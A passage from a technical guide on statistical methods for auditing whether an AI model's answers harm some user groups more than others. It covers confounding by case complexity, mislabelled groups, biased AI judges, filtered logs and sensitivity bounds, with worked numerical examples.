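The example of disputed disability claims showed that a hidden difference in difficulty can create the whole 8-point gap in benefits advice. The size of such a bias depends on two differences. Suppose the assistant gives harmful answers to 24% of complex benefits cases and 8% of simple ones, whichever group asks. Complex cases make up 75% of group 1's benefits cases and 25% of group 0's. The harm rates are then

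- group 1: 0.75 × 24% + 0.25 × 8% = 20%,
- group 0: 0.25 × 24% + 0.75 × 8% = 12%.

These are again the rates in the original table, although the true gap is zero. The bias is the difference between the groups in the share of complex cases, multiplied by the difference in harm between complex and simple cases:

bias = (0.75 − 0.25) × (24 − 8) = 0.5 × 16 = 8 points.

If group 0 had the more complex cases instead, the bias would be in the opposite direction and could cancel a real gap of 8 points.

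A hidden variable does not bias a comparison between two groups if it is distributed the same way in both or has no effect on the outcome. For example, complexity would not matter if both groups had the same share of complex cases, or if the assistant handled complex and simple cases equally well. A sensitivity analysis calculates how large the difference between the groups and the effect on the outcome would have to be to explain a gap.

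A larger log narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the bias from a hidden confounder. With 100 benefits questions, split between the groups as before, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −7 to 23 points. With 10,000 it would run from 6.5 to 9.5, and with a million from 7.9 to 8.1. Only the interval from the smallest log contains the true gap of zero. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) recommends using part of a large sample to improve the study's design, because a larger sample does little to reduce the uncertainty from hidden confounders.

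### Why a search makes the problem worse

An average mixes contexts where the bias is large with contexts where it is small or negative, but a search picks out the contexts where it is largest. Suppose an assistant answers equal numbers of questions about three topics, and in each topic complex cases are 16 percentage points more likely than simple ones to get a harmful answer.

| Topic | True gap | Extra share of complex cases in group 1 | Bias | Estimated gap |
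|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 0 points | 50 points | +8 points | 8 points |
| Tax | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Visas | 6 | −25 | −4 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | | +1.3 | 4.3 |

The average is off by 1.3 points, but the ranking is completely reversed. Even with plenty of data, a forest would rank benefits first, although the assistant treats the groups identically there, and visas last, although that is where it treats group 1 worst.

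Safeguards against chance findings do not correct for a hidden difference in complexity. If the auditor picks the benefits subgroup in one half of the log and tests it in the other, the false gap will appear again because both halves contain the same difference. Honest estimation and corrections for multiple tests fail for the same reason.

*Protocols for Observational Studies* uses data on Black and white adults from a US health survey to demonstrate the problem. After matching on age and gender, people with black hair had higher systolic blood pressure than others, with a 95% interval for the difference of 4.0 to 7.5 mmHg. Race was the hidden confounder. About 70% of Black participants had black hair, compared with 5% of white participants, and Black Americans have higher blood pressure on average. A tree-based search for subgroups then found that black hair appeared to have a larger effect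 from the age of 38. The racial difference in blood pressure is larger among older people, so the search had found the subgroup with more confounding. Among 75 laboratory measurements, vitamin D had the strongest association with both black hair and race. Adjusting for race removed its association with hair colour.

Calculating residuals, as the grf package does, removes only the confounding that the recorded variables capture. *Splitting the Difference* (Ihlo and Behr, 2026) gives an example with six observations and a treatment that affects nobody. One feature is a confounder, and a second feature partly overlaps with it. The original causal forest rule would split on the second feature, because the estimated effect is 0.5 on one side and 0 on the other. Taking residuals removes this false difference if the log contains the confounder, but otherwise leaves it unchanged. Ihlo and Behr propose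 a rule to distinguish splits that correct bias from those that find real variation, but they too assume that the data include every confounder.

Under some conditions, the ranking survives. *Precrop Payoffs* (2025), which used causal forests to study crop rotation in four countries, proves that hidden confounding can shift every estimate by the same constant:

estimated gap in context x = τ(x) + constant.

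The estimates are then all wrong, but the differences between contexts are right. For this to hold, the hidden variable must add the same amount to the outcome in every context and for both groups, and it must differ between the groups by the same amount in every context. The benefits and recipes example fails the first requirement, because complexity affects answers about benefits but not recipes.

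Unmeasured case complexity can distort even a comparison of two model versions on the same topic. Suppose the old version gives harmful answers to 24% of complex benefits cases and the new version to 14%, while both give them to 8% of simple cases. If one user group's share of complex cases is 50 percentage points higher than the other's, the estimated gap between the groups falls from 8 points (0.5 × 16) to 3 (0.5 × 6). The new version would seem fairer, although neither version treated the groups differently.

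An auditor should therefore ask whether the hidden variable is likely to vary across the contexts in the ranking. *Protocols for Observational Studies* discusses a malaria programme in Nigeria that seemed to help young children most. The investigators assigned whole villages to treatment, so any bias in choosing the villages probably affected young and old alike. In a benefits log, by contrast, the difference in claim complexity between user groups could easily be larger for disability claims than for child benefit.

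Obtaining a missing variable for part of the data can also help. *Precrop Payoffs* had soil data only for the United States, where adding five soil measurements barely changed the results. An auditor could similarly find out whether each user in one country is on the paid tier and add that variable to the analysis, but would learn nothing about the variables still missing.

### Conversations with several turns

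Longer conversations add another problem, because the user and the system both shape the history. Fresh and Shin consider experiments that randomly assign people to a polite or a rude chatbot. In their example, a therapist and an internet troll both get the rude one. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll makes it worse. The later messages therefore depend on who the person is, even though the assignment was random, and in a deployment log the starting conditions aren't random either.

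In a harm audit, the conversation history can be both a confounder and a mediator. Suppose 60% of group 1's first answers are vague, compared with 20% of group 0's, and second answers are harmful 20% of the time after a vague first answer and 10% of the time after a clear one. The harm rate for second answers is then 16% in group 1 and 12% in group 0. If group 1 gets more vague first answers because the assistant misreads its dialect, the 4-point gap is part of how the assistant treats the group, and adjusting for the first answer would wrongly remove it. If the reason is that group 1 has more complex cases, the gap is confounding and the auditor should remove it, though both causes could be present at once.

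Adjusting for history can also create a gap where there was none. Suppose half of each group's cases are complex, and second answers are harmful in 24% of complex cases and 8% of simple ones. Both groups then have a harm rate of 16%. Suppose also that the assistant gives a vague first answer to everyone in group 1, but only to people with complex cases in group 0. Among conversations that start with a vague answer, half of group 1's cases are complex, but all of group 0's are. The harm rate in those conversations is 16% for group 1 and 24% for group 0, so the assistant seems to treat group 0 worse by 8 percentage points.

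To estimate the effect of a later message, Fresh and Shin need to assume sequential ignorability, which means that, given the conversation so far, no unmeasured factor influences both the next message and the outcome. They also need every kind of message being compared to have some chance of following each history. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold in practice, partly because long conversations are nearly unique.

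The simplest solution is to audit only first answers. An auditor who cares about harm that builds up over time could instead treat each conversation as one unit, record whether it contained any harmful answer, and adjust only for what came before the conversation. The result would include the effects of what users said during the conversation, so it would measure the total difference between the groups, not how the assistant responds to a given message. If the assistant has account memory, even a first answer can depend on earlier history that doesn't appear in the conversation.

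### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the treatment cannot have had an effect, so any difference is a sign of bias. *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018) gives the example of studying whether acute stress causes deaths from heart disease, with cancer deaths as the negative control outcome. If cancer deaths also rose, the stressed people probably differed from the others in some way besides stress. *Multiply Robust Causal Inference with Double Negative Control Adjustment* (2018) says that a good control shares the hidden confounders of the real comparison as far as possible.

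Suppose the treatment is a name that users added to their profiles in June. The name cannot have affected the answers they got in May. If answers about benefits were already more harmful for group 1 in May, the June gap is at least partly due to something else, such as complexity or dialect.

This check also works for a whole forest. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) uses outcomes measured before treatment to test methods of estimating effects, because the true effect on those outcomes is zero in every context. An auditor could do the same by growing a forest on the May answers. If benefits questions again had the largest estimated gap, the auditor should doubt that they belong first in the June ranking.

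A negative control exposure is a treatment that cannot affect the outcome. For example, some users may leave their profile name blank but state their group in a survey. If group 1 still gets more harmful answers among these users, the name cannot be the reason. *Undersmoothed LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting and Synthetic Negative Control Exposures* (2025) notes that detecting hidden confounding with such a control requires further assumptions about how the hidden variables relate to the real treatment and the control. In this example, users who leave their names blank might have different kinds of cases from other users.

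A negative control that shows no gap between user groups does not rule out all hidden confounding. Frazier, Heng and Zhou (2026) point out in *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* that different hidden variables may affect different outcomes, and that the same variable may affect them to different degrees. For example, the delay before an answer begins could be a negative control for hidden routing, since a smaller model may respond faster, but it would reveal little about how complex users' cases are.

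For the same reason, the auditor can't just subtract the control gap. Suppose the May questions were easier, so complexity added 6 points to the harm rate instead of 16. The control gap would be 3 points (0.5 × 6), and subtracting it from the June gap of 8 points would leave a false gap of 5 points.

De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) note in *Hidden yet quantifiable* that tests based on negative controls detect confounding but do not measure its strength, so with enough data they reject even a study with negligible confounding. An auditor with millions of conversations should therefore report the size of the gap on the negative control as well as its p-value.

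### Proxies for a hidden variable

An auditor could also have a language model guess whether each case is complex and use the guess as a proxy, a measured variable that carries information about a hidden one. But adjusting for an imperfect proxy removes only part of the bias. If the guess is right 90% of the time in both groups, the gap among benefits questions with the same guess is still 3.4 points, although the true gap is zero.

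Proximal causal inference uses two proxies, Z and W, to remove the remaining confounding. Suppose each proxy is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Benefits questions | Group 1: W says complex | Group 1: harmful | Group 0: W says complex | Group 0: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z says complex | 87.1% | 23.4% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Z says simple | 30.0% | 12.0% | 12.9% | 8.6% |

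Z does not affect harm itself, so within a group, the harm rates in the two rows differ only because the share of complex cases differs. W shows how large that difference is. All four cells fit the same line:

harm rate = 6% + 20% × (share of questions that W calls complex).

According to W, 58% of the 10,000 benefits questions are complex. At that share, the predicted harm rate is 6% + 0.58 × 20% = 17.6% for both groups, so the adjusted gap is zero. If the assistant treated the groups differently, the line relating harm rate to the share of complex questions would differ between them.

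Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, list the conditions. In this example, they are:

- Given the true complexity and the measured context, the mistakes in Z and W are unrelated.
- W does not depend on the user's group once complexity is fixed.
- Z is unrelated to harm once group and complexity are fixed.
- Both proxies carry enough information about complexity.

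*Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (2026) explains the last condition, called completeness, as ruling out hidden differences that the proxies don't reflect. If complexity had five levels instead of two, a yes-or-no guess would not satisfy this condition.

Chen and colleagues used language models to guess a hidden heart condition from hospital notes, and used two such guesses as proxies for the condition. They recommend taking the two proxies from separate texts written before the treatment, because guesses from the same text share mistakes. In their experiments, they also needed two different language models. They check how strongly the proxies are associated and stop if the association looks wrong. Estimates that passed this check had little bias, while those that failed it were often biased.

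The method is harder to apply to a chatbot log. Chen and colleagues assume that the text is only a record and does not affect the treatment or the outcome. A prompt violates that assumption because the assistant acts on it. The auditor would need other texts, such as two earlier conversations that the assistant had no access to. The language model might also misjudge complexity more often in group 1's dialect, which would make W depend on the group.

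If suitable proxies exist, an auditor can use them to estimate gaps by context. *Proximal Causal Learning of Conditional Average Treatment Effects* (Sverdrup and Cui, 2023) replaces the harm model and weights in AIPW with versions based on the two proxies, then fits a prediction model, such as a random forest, to the resulting scores. *ProximalFM* (2026) also estimates effects by context from two sets of proxies. For conversations with several turns, *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and Cui, 2020) covers treatments that change over time.

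*On Proximal Causal Learning with Many Hidden Confounders* (2020) observes that companies' detailed records of users and products often contain many possible proxies. But Jung (2026), in *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding*, warns that the usual calculation becomes difficult when the proxies contain many variables, as text embeddings do. Jung's method learns a short summary of the covariates and proxies that makes the treatment groups comparable. Analysts then don't have to decide which variable serves as Z and which as W, but the proxies must still contain the information needed to make the groups comparable. For example, the method cannot correct for whether a claim is disputed if nothing in the records reflects it.

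## Wrong group labels, biased harm scores and selective logs

An auditor who measured every confounder could still get the wrong harm gap if the group labels or harm scores are incorrect, or if the log is missing a larger share of one group's harmful answers than of the other's.

### Guessed group labels

Logs seldom record users' demographics, so auditors guess them from names, language or location. These signals can be hard to interpret. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, 11.3% of conversations whose recorded country was Australia were in Persian and 3.1% were in Yoruba. Those conversations could have come from migrants, a few heavy users, or people elsewhere connecting through Australia.

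Suppose an auditor of the benefits and recipes log gets 10% of the labels wrong at random. The result for benefits questions follows.

| Label | Really group 1 | Really group 0 | Harmful / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6,300 | 300 | 1,296 / 6,600 (19.6%) |
| Group 0 | 700 | 2,700 | 464 / 3,400 (13.6%) |

The gap shrinks from 8 points to 6.0 because each labelled group is now a mixture of both real groups. In general,

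measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b),

where a is the share of conversations labelled group 1 that really belong to group 0, and b is the share labelled group 0 that really belong to group 1. Here the calculation is 8 × (1 − 0.045 − 0.206) = 6.0. As with a hidden confounder, a larger log would not remove the error.

Random errors can also change the ranking of contexts, because they shrink the measured gap most where one group is rare. In the earlier asylum example, 990 questions came from group 1 and ten from group 0. With 10% of the labels wrong, 99 of the 108 questions labelled group 0 would come from group 1, and the measured gap would shrink from 20 points to 1.6. A causal forest would then rank asylum advice below benefits advice, however much data it had.

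If labeling errors are related to harm, the measured gap can grow or shrink. Suppose the auditor's only mistake is to label 700 of group 1's 7,000 benefits conversations as group 0's. The effect on the gap depends on how often the answers in those 700 conversations were harmful.

| Harm rate among the 700 | Measured gap |
|---|---|
| 12% | 8.9 points |
| 20% (same as the rest of group 1) | 6.5 |
| 40% | 0.5 |
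| 50% | −2.5 |

The harm rate among the group 1 members whom the auditor misses could be low if the auditor guesses group from dialect and the assistant misreads that dialect. The missed members would then be those who write like group 0 and get equally good answers. The rate could be high if the auditor misses people who write very short prompts, which give little evidence of the user's group and also leave out facts the assistant needs.

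Farahat (2026) found errors of this kind in a study of 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements, *Who Is the Regression About?* A language model labelled each job as remote or not, and Farahat estimated how much more the remote jobs paid. The model rarely called an office job remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid about 8% more than similar ones it caught. The estimated pay gap was about 9%, compared with about 15% after correction. Roughly two thirds of the error came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many.

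The usual check, reading a sample of the jobs labelled remote, would have found almost nothing wrong. Farahat recommends checking random samples from both labelled groups, across all kinds of context, without showing the checkers the outcome. To check user group labels, the auditor would usually have to ask a sample of users which group they belong to, since this is rarely clear from a conversation.

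The people who are easiest to classify may be unusual, so keeping only the most confident guesses does not solve the problem. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) examined a dataset of tweets that an earlier model had rated at least 99.9% likely to be in African American English, based on vocabulary and location. Paid crowdworkers had rewritten each tweet in standard American English. They also made the text more formal, and in over 10% of pairs the original contained more swear words. An auditor who compared a chatbot's answers to the two versions could therefore mistake an effect of swearing for an effect of dialect.

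### What an auditor can learn without group labels

Sometimes the auditor has one dataset with outcomes but no groups, and another with groups but no outcomes. A common way to combine them in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses census data to estimate the probability of each race from a person's surname and address. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that such data generally cannot determine the gap between groups, even with unlimited records. There are two exceptions:

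- The shared variables, such as surname and address, perfectly predict either the group or the outcome for each person.
- Among people with the same values of those variables, group and outcome are unrelated.

In all other cases, the data give only a range of possible gaps. Suppose the 10,000 benefits questions are split equally between two areas, and the auditor knows each area's harm rate and mix of groups but not which group each user belongs to.

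| Area | Questions | From group 1 | Harmful answers | Harmful answers that could be group 1's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5,000 | 4,500 | 960 | 460 to 960 |
| South | 5,000 | 2,500 | 800 | 0 to 800 |

In the north, group 0 asked only 500 questions, so at least 460 of the 960 harmful answers went to group 1. Across both areas, group 1 received between 460 and 1,760 harmful answers, and group 0 received the rest. Group 1's harm rate therefore ranges from 6.6%, when group 0's is 43.3%, to 25.1%, when group 0's is 0%. The gap (group 1 minus group 0) is between −36.8 and 25.1 points.

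The auditor could get a single number by assuming that group and harm are unrelated within each area. In the example, this gives a gap of 1.5 points, but the true gap is 8. Kallus and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic in most cases, because a surname and an address are unlikely to capture everything that connects group and outcome.

Better guesses narrow the range, but they have to be very accurate to show which group fares worse. If the auditor could guess the group correctly for about 96% of the benefits questions, with equal numbers of errors in each direction, the gap could still be anywhere from −2.8 to 17.2 points. At 98%, the range would be 2.9 to 12.4, so the auditor could at least tell that group 1 fares worse. In real data, Kallus and colleagues found a wide range of possible racial gaps in mortgage lending when they used location and income, but a narrow range in a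 study of drug doses when they used genetic data.

These ranges also assume that the second dataset describes the same people. Census figures for an area could mislead an auditor if the residents who use the assistant differ from those who don't.

### AI judges that score groups differently

Few auditors can afford to have people score a whole log, so many would use an AI judge, a language model that decides whether each answer is harmful. If the judge makes different errors for different groups, its scores can create an apparent difference in harm between them or hide a real one.

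In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The judges were generally more lenient in languages with less training data. When the researchers applied one passing score to every language, pass rates differed by up to 43 percentage points. For safety questions, the difference was 19.6 points with GPT-4.1 mini and 32.7 with Qwen3-32B. The usual check did not reveal the problem, because the judges still picked the better of two answers in the same language more than 90% of the time.

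For dialects, the direction of the error depends on the tool. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, used a language model to rewrite image requests in five English dialects and ran them through safety filters. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but about 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation tool instead missed more harmful requests in African American English, catching 3.1 points fewer than the 30.0% it caught in standard English.

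Reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, show a similarly mixed pattern. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences less often for texts in African American English, by 4% on average. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that they favoured single words specific to the dialect but penalised the dialect in some full reasoning problems, depending on the task and the model. An auditor therefore can't assume that one correction for dialect will suit every task and model.

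Judges may also be less reliable for benefits advice than for more obvious harms. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges rate the same answers in six languages. They measured how consistently each judge rated an answer's safety across languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.80 for topics such as violence but 0.46 for advice in regulated fields and automated decisions. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because this measure can be low when nearly all the ratings are the same.

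### Correcting the scores with human labels

Suppose a judge catches 90% of the harmful benefits answers given to group 0 but only 50% of those given to group 1, who write in a language where it is lenient. It also flags 5% of harmless answers in both groups. It would flag

- group 1: 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 5% = 14.0%,
- group 0: 0.12 × 90% + 0.88 × 5% = 15.2%.

The true gap of 8 points would appear as −1.2. To correct it, the auditor has people score a random sample of answers from each group. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from medical testing, uses the sample to estimate the judge's error rates and then reverses their effect:

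true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

For group 1 this gives (14% − 5%) / (50% − 5%) = 20%, and for group 0 it gives (15.2% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 12%.

Prediction-powered inference is simpler. The auditor takes the rate at which the judge flags answers in the whole log and subtracts the judge's average error in the human-scored sample. In group 1's sample, the judge would flag 14% of answers and people would mark 20% as harmful, so the auditor adds 6 points to the judge's rate for that group. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

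Each group needs its own human-scored sample. If the auditor applied group 0's error rates to both groups, group 1's corrected rate would be 10.6% and the gap would still have the wrong sign. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem when comparing two AI models on biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but with shared error rates, the correction for one judge put the more accurate model 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49). A prediction-powered method with separate samples correctly put that model ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points, because the judge was barely better than chance for one of the models.

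The sample must also measure both false alarms and missed harms. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports tests of five open moderation systems in eleven languages. Two of its three authors work for a company that sells safety software. The tests showed that counting only false alarms could make the language a system handled worst look the most fairly treated.

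The amount of human scoring limits the precision of the result. With 500 human-scored answers per group, the standard error of the corrected gap in the example would be about 2.1 points, compared with 2.3 if the auditor used only the human scores. A more accurate judge would reduce the error further. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared two correction methods on four datasets, and both came closer to the reference results on average than a small expert-scored sample alone.

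To use the correction in a causal forest, the auditor can replace each harm score with

judge's score + (human score − judge's score) / probability of human scoring,

leaving out the second term for answers that nobody checked. If the auditor chose the answers at random with known probabilities, the new scores have the right average in every context. But they are very noisy. If people check 5% of answers, a harmful answer that the judge missed gets a score of 20.

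*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a method that combines several imperfect measurements without human scores, but it requires stronger assumptions about the AI's errors. Zhou and colleagues found that different judges tend to be lenient towards the same languages, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that their scores are right.

Human scorers can be biased too. Sabadin and colleagues describe research in which people were less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning that its author probably wrote in African American English. Scorers who speak the dialect are therefore better than scorers who have to guess what a phrase means.

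### Who appears in the log

A log can also create a gap by what it leaves out. The path is

user group → inclusion in the log ← harmful answer.

Group and harm both affect whether a conversation is logged, so an auditor who looks only at logged conversations may find a link between the two that doesn't exist among all conversations. One version of WildChat excludes conversations flagged as toxic. Suppose harmful means toxic, 12% of each group's conversations are toxic, and the filter makes the same errors as the judge above. For every 1,000 conversations per group, the filter leaves the following:

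| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations left | 60 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Harmless conversations left | 836 of 880 | 836 of 880 |
| Harm rate in the log | 6.7% | 1.4% |

The log shows a gap of 5.3 points where none exists because the filter removed a larger share of harmful conversations from one group than from the other. If it had removed the same share from both, the two rates would have stayed equal. An auditor should therefore use the unfiltered log if possible.

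Users who leave can have the same effect. In the earlier example, half of each group's cases are complex, and answers are harmful in 24% of complex cases and 8% of simple ones, or 16% overall. If half of group 0's users with complex cases go to an adviser instead, while group 1's stay because they have nowhere else to go, group 0's rate falls to 13.3% and a gap of 2.7 points appears. Comparing only each user's first conversation would avoid this. Reported harms have a similar problem because they depend on who complains, which reversed the gap in the earlier complaints example.

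Public logs also attract particular kinds of user. WildChat's offer of free access probably drew enthusiasts and people who don't mind others reading their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* warns that the log may over-represent certain users, platforms, models and kinds of use, and that its comparisons between countries are not nationally representative. In its Australian sample, 61.1% of conversations were about work, compared with 37.3% in OpenAI's global figures, though the two samples also differ in dates and methods. The mix also changed quickly, with personal and social conversations rising from less than 10% of the Australian sample in most months before December 2024 to 60% in June 2025.

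A language model assigned the study's topic labels, and the researchers did not check most of them against human judgements. Adjusting for these labels would remove only part of the confounding, as with any imperfect proxy.

### Privacy and aggregation

The most direct way to avoid guessing users' groups is to ask them and link their answers to their conversations, but there are good reasons to restrict this. A record that connects someone's ethnicity to a question about asylum or debt could seriously harm them if it leaked. People also fear misuse by the organisation that holds the data. Kallus and colleagues cite evidence that US patients are reluctant to disclose their race for fear of discrimination.

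A regulator can't easily detect discrimination without knowing who belongs to which group. US law bars lenders from collecting applicants' race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, but allows it for mortgages. When the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau investigated car loans from Ally Bank, it had to estimate borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses. That analysis supported a $98 million settlement, but later studies of mortgage data found that such estimates tend to overstate racial gaps.

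Publishing only totals protects individuals but can make an audit impossible. If a developer releases only harm rates and group sizes by area, the auditor can again say only that the gap is between −36.8 and 25.1 points. If the developer hides every count below 20, it removes the ten asylum questions from group 0 and any evidence about the largest gap. A developer could instead run the forest on its own linked records and release only the estimated gap for each large enough context, but outsiders would have to trust its labels and scores.

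Another compromise is to flip a known share of the labels on purpose, so that no single record proves which group a user belongs to. If the developer flips 10% at random and publishes that rate, an auditor can divide the measured gap of 6.0 points in benefits advice by 0.75 to recover the true gap of 8 points. The audit then needs about 1.8 times as many benefits conversations for the same precision, and far more in contexts such as asylum advice, where one group is rare.

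## How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

With a sensitivity analysis, an auditor calculates how strong a confounder that nobody recorded would have to be to explain a gap, then decides whether that strength is plausible. In *Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors*, Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) trace the idea to an argument about smoking by Cornfield and colleagues. An unmeasured hormone could explain the link between smoking and lung cancer only if it made people nine times as likely to smoke, which was unrealistic.

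### Gamma and Lambda

Two common measures of a hidden confounder's strength use the odds that a conversation came from group 1, meaning the probability that it did divided by the probability that it did not. Let odds(x) be these odds given the measured context x, and odds(x, u) the odds given x and the value u of a hidden variable U.

The marginal sensitivity model uses a number Λ (Lambda) to limit how much knowing U could change the odds:

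1/Λ ≤ odds(x, u) / odds(x) ≤ Λ.

Rosenbaum's model uses Γ (Gamma) to compare two conversations that have the same context but different hidden values, u and u′:

1/Γ ≤ odds(x, u) / odds(x, u′) ≤ Γ.

Without hidden confounding, Γ and Λ are both 1. The earlier finding that a confounder would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal refers to Γ. Some papers use Γ for the ratio called Λ here, so readers should check which ratio a paper uses.

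In the earlier example of case complexity, 75% of group 1's benefits questions were complex, compared with 25% of group 0's. Group 1 therefore asked 5,250 complex questions and 1,750 simple ones, while group 0 asked 750 complex questions and 2,250 simple ones.

| Benefits questions | Odds of group 1 | Relative to all benefits questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7,000 / 3,000 = 2.33 | 1 |
| Complex | 5,250 / 750 = 7 | 3 |
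| Simple | 1,750 / 2,250 = 0.78 | 1/3 |

Λ is 3, the largest change from the overall odds in either direction. Γ is 7 / 0.78 = 9, which equals Λ², the largest value Γ can take for a given Λ. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) uses this bound to compare the two models.

Λ is also the largest ratio between the two groups' shares of any kind of case, which here is 75% / 25% = 3.

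### Bounds on the benefits gap

The benefits gap is the difference between two harm rates, one if all the questions had come from group 1 and one if they had all come from group 0. The log contains only part of each. Group 1 asked 70% of the questions and had a harm rate of 20%, so the first rate is

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × a,

where a is the harm rate that group 0's questions would have had if they had come from group 1. Without confounding, a would be 20%. If no kind of case is more than Λ times as common in one group as in the other, a is at least 20% / Λ. Similarly, the second rate is

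0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × b,

where b is the rate that group 1's questions would have had if they had come from group 0, and is at most 12% × Λ. Subtracting the largest possible second rate from the smallest possible first rate gives the lower bound on the gap:

0.14 + 0.06/Λ − 0.036 − 0.084Λ = 0.104 + 0.06/Λ − 0.084Λ.

This is 8 points when Λ is 1, 1.8 points when Λ is 1.5, and zero when Λ is 1.67. When Λ is 3, the gap could be anywhere from −12.8 to 25.6 points. (The formula for the lower bound holds for Λ up to 7.3, beyond which b cannot rise as fast as Λ.)

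The threshold of 1.67 is the ratio of the two harm rates, 20% / 12%. The threshold equals this ratio for any yes-or-no harm if the two rates add up to no more than 100%. A confounder this weak could explain the whole gap only if it determined harm completely. For example, 20% of group 1's questions and 12% of group 0's might be ones that the assistant answers harmfully no matter who asks them. The ratio of those shares is 1.67, and Γ is 1.83.

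Case complexity predicts harm only loosely, with harmful answers to 24% of complex cases and 8% of simple ones, so it needs a Λ of 3 to create the same gap. A confounder therefore needs a Λ of at least 1.67 to explain the whole gap, but a Λ that high may not be enough.

Sampling error lowers the threshold further. With 10,000 benefits questions, the lower bound at Λ = 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so its 95% interval almost reaches zero. The auditor should report that the gap withstands a Λ of about 1.5 rather than 1.67.

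### Estimating bounds for every context

A real log has too many contexts for this calculation by hand. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2018), in *Interval Estimation of Individual-Level Causal Effects Under Unobserved Confounding*, estimate bounds on the gap in each context (the CATE) by averaging outcomes from similar contexts with inverse-propensity weights. Because hidden confounding makes the correct weights uncertain, they let each weight vary between

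1/(Λe) + 1 − 1/Λ and Λ/e + 1 − Λ,

where e is the probability of the group the conversation came from. They then find the weights that give the lowest and highest averages.

At Λ = 1.5, a benefits question from group 1 can have any weight from 1.29 to 1.64, instead of the usual 1.43. Giving harmful answers the smallest weight and harmless ones the largest lowers group 1's harm rate to 16.4%. Doing the opposite for group 0 raises its rate to 19.4%, so the lower bound on the gap is −3.0 points.

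That is lower than the 1.8 points calculated above because the method leaves out a constraint. Group 1's true weights must average 1.43, but the extreme weights average 1.57. Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues (2023) object in *B-Learner* that this method and some similar ones do not impose everything the marginal sensitivity model implies, although Kallus and colleagues describe their bounds as the tightest possible. With the constraint, the two rates are 18.0% and 16.2% and the lower bound is 1.8 points again, so whether a gap remains in this case depends on the choice of method.

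The B-Learner imposes the constraint and works with any prediction method. It calculates a score for each conversation and then trains a model, such as a random forest, to predict the score from the context. For a fairly rare yes-or-no harm, the score for the lower bound simplifies to

[ W·Y + (1 − W)·μ₁/Λ + W·(1 − e)/e · (Y − μ₁)/Λ ] − [ (1 − W)·Y + W·Λμ₀ + (1 − W)·e/(1 − e) · Λ(Y − μ₀) ],

where e is the propensity score and μ₁ and μ₀ are the predicted harm rates. Its average over benefits questions is 1.8 points at Λ = 1.5. With Λ = 1 it becomes the ordinary AIPW score. As with AIPW, small errors in the first models cause much smaller errors in the result. An auditor could use these scores alongside a causal forest to attach a lower bound to each context it finds.

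Yadlowsky and colleagues estimate bounds under Rosenbaum's model instead. To find the lowest plausible harm rate, they train a model that counts squared errors Γ times as heavily when the prediction is too high. For a yes-or-no harm, this divides the odds of harm by Γ. The lower bound on the benefits gap is 2.8 points at Γ = 1.5 and reaches zero at Γ = 1.83.

Newer research has made such bounds easier to calculate. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) uses neural networks trained in advance to calculate bounds, including bounds on the CATE, under both of these models and several others. The user still has to choose how strong a hidden confounder to assume.

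*Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung and Kang, 2026) avoids that choice by proving that the propensity score alone limits how far the observed outcomes can differ from those under an intervention. This is useful for outcomes with no natural maximum, but it cannot determine the direction of a gap in a yes-or-no harm. If nothing limits the confounder, a and b in the benefits example could each range from 0% to 100%. The gap could then range from −59.6 to 40.4 points, and such a range includes zero for any yes-or-no harm.

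### Limiting the average instead of the worst case

Λ and Γ depend on the most extreme kind of case, however rare it is. Suppose one kind of question makes up 1 in 1,000 of group 1's questions and 1 in 50,000 of group 0's. Then Λ is at least 50, even though these questions could shift the gap by at most 0.1 points.

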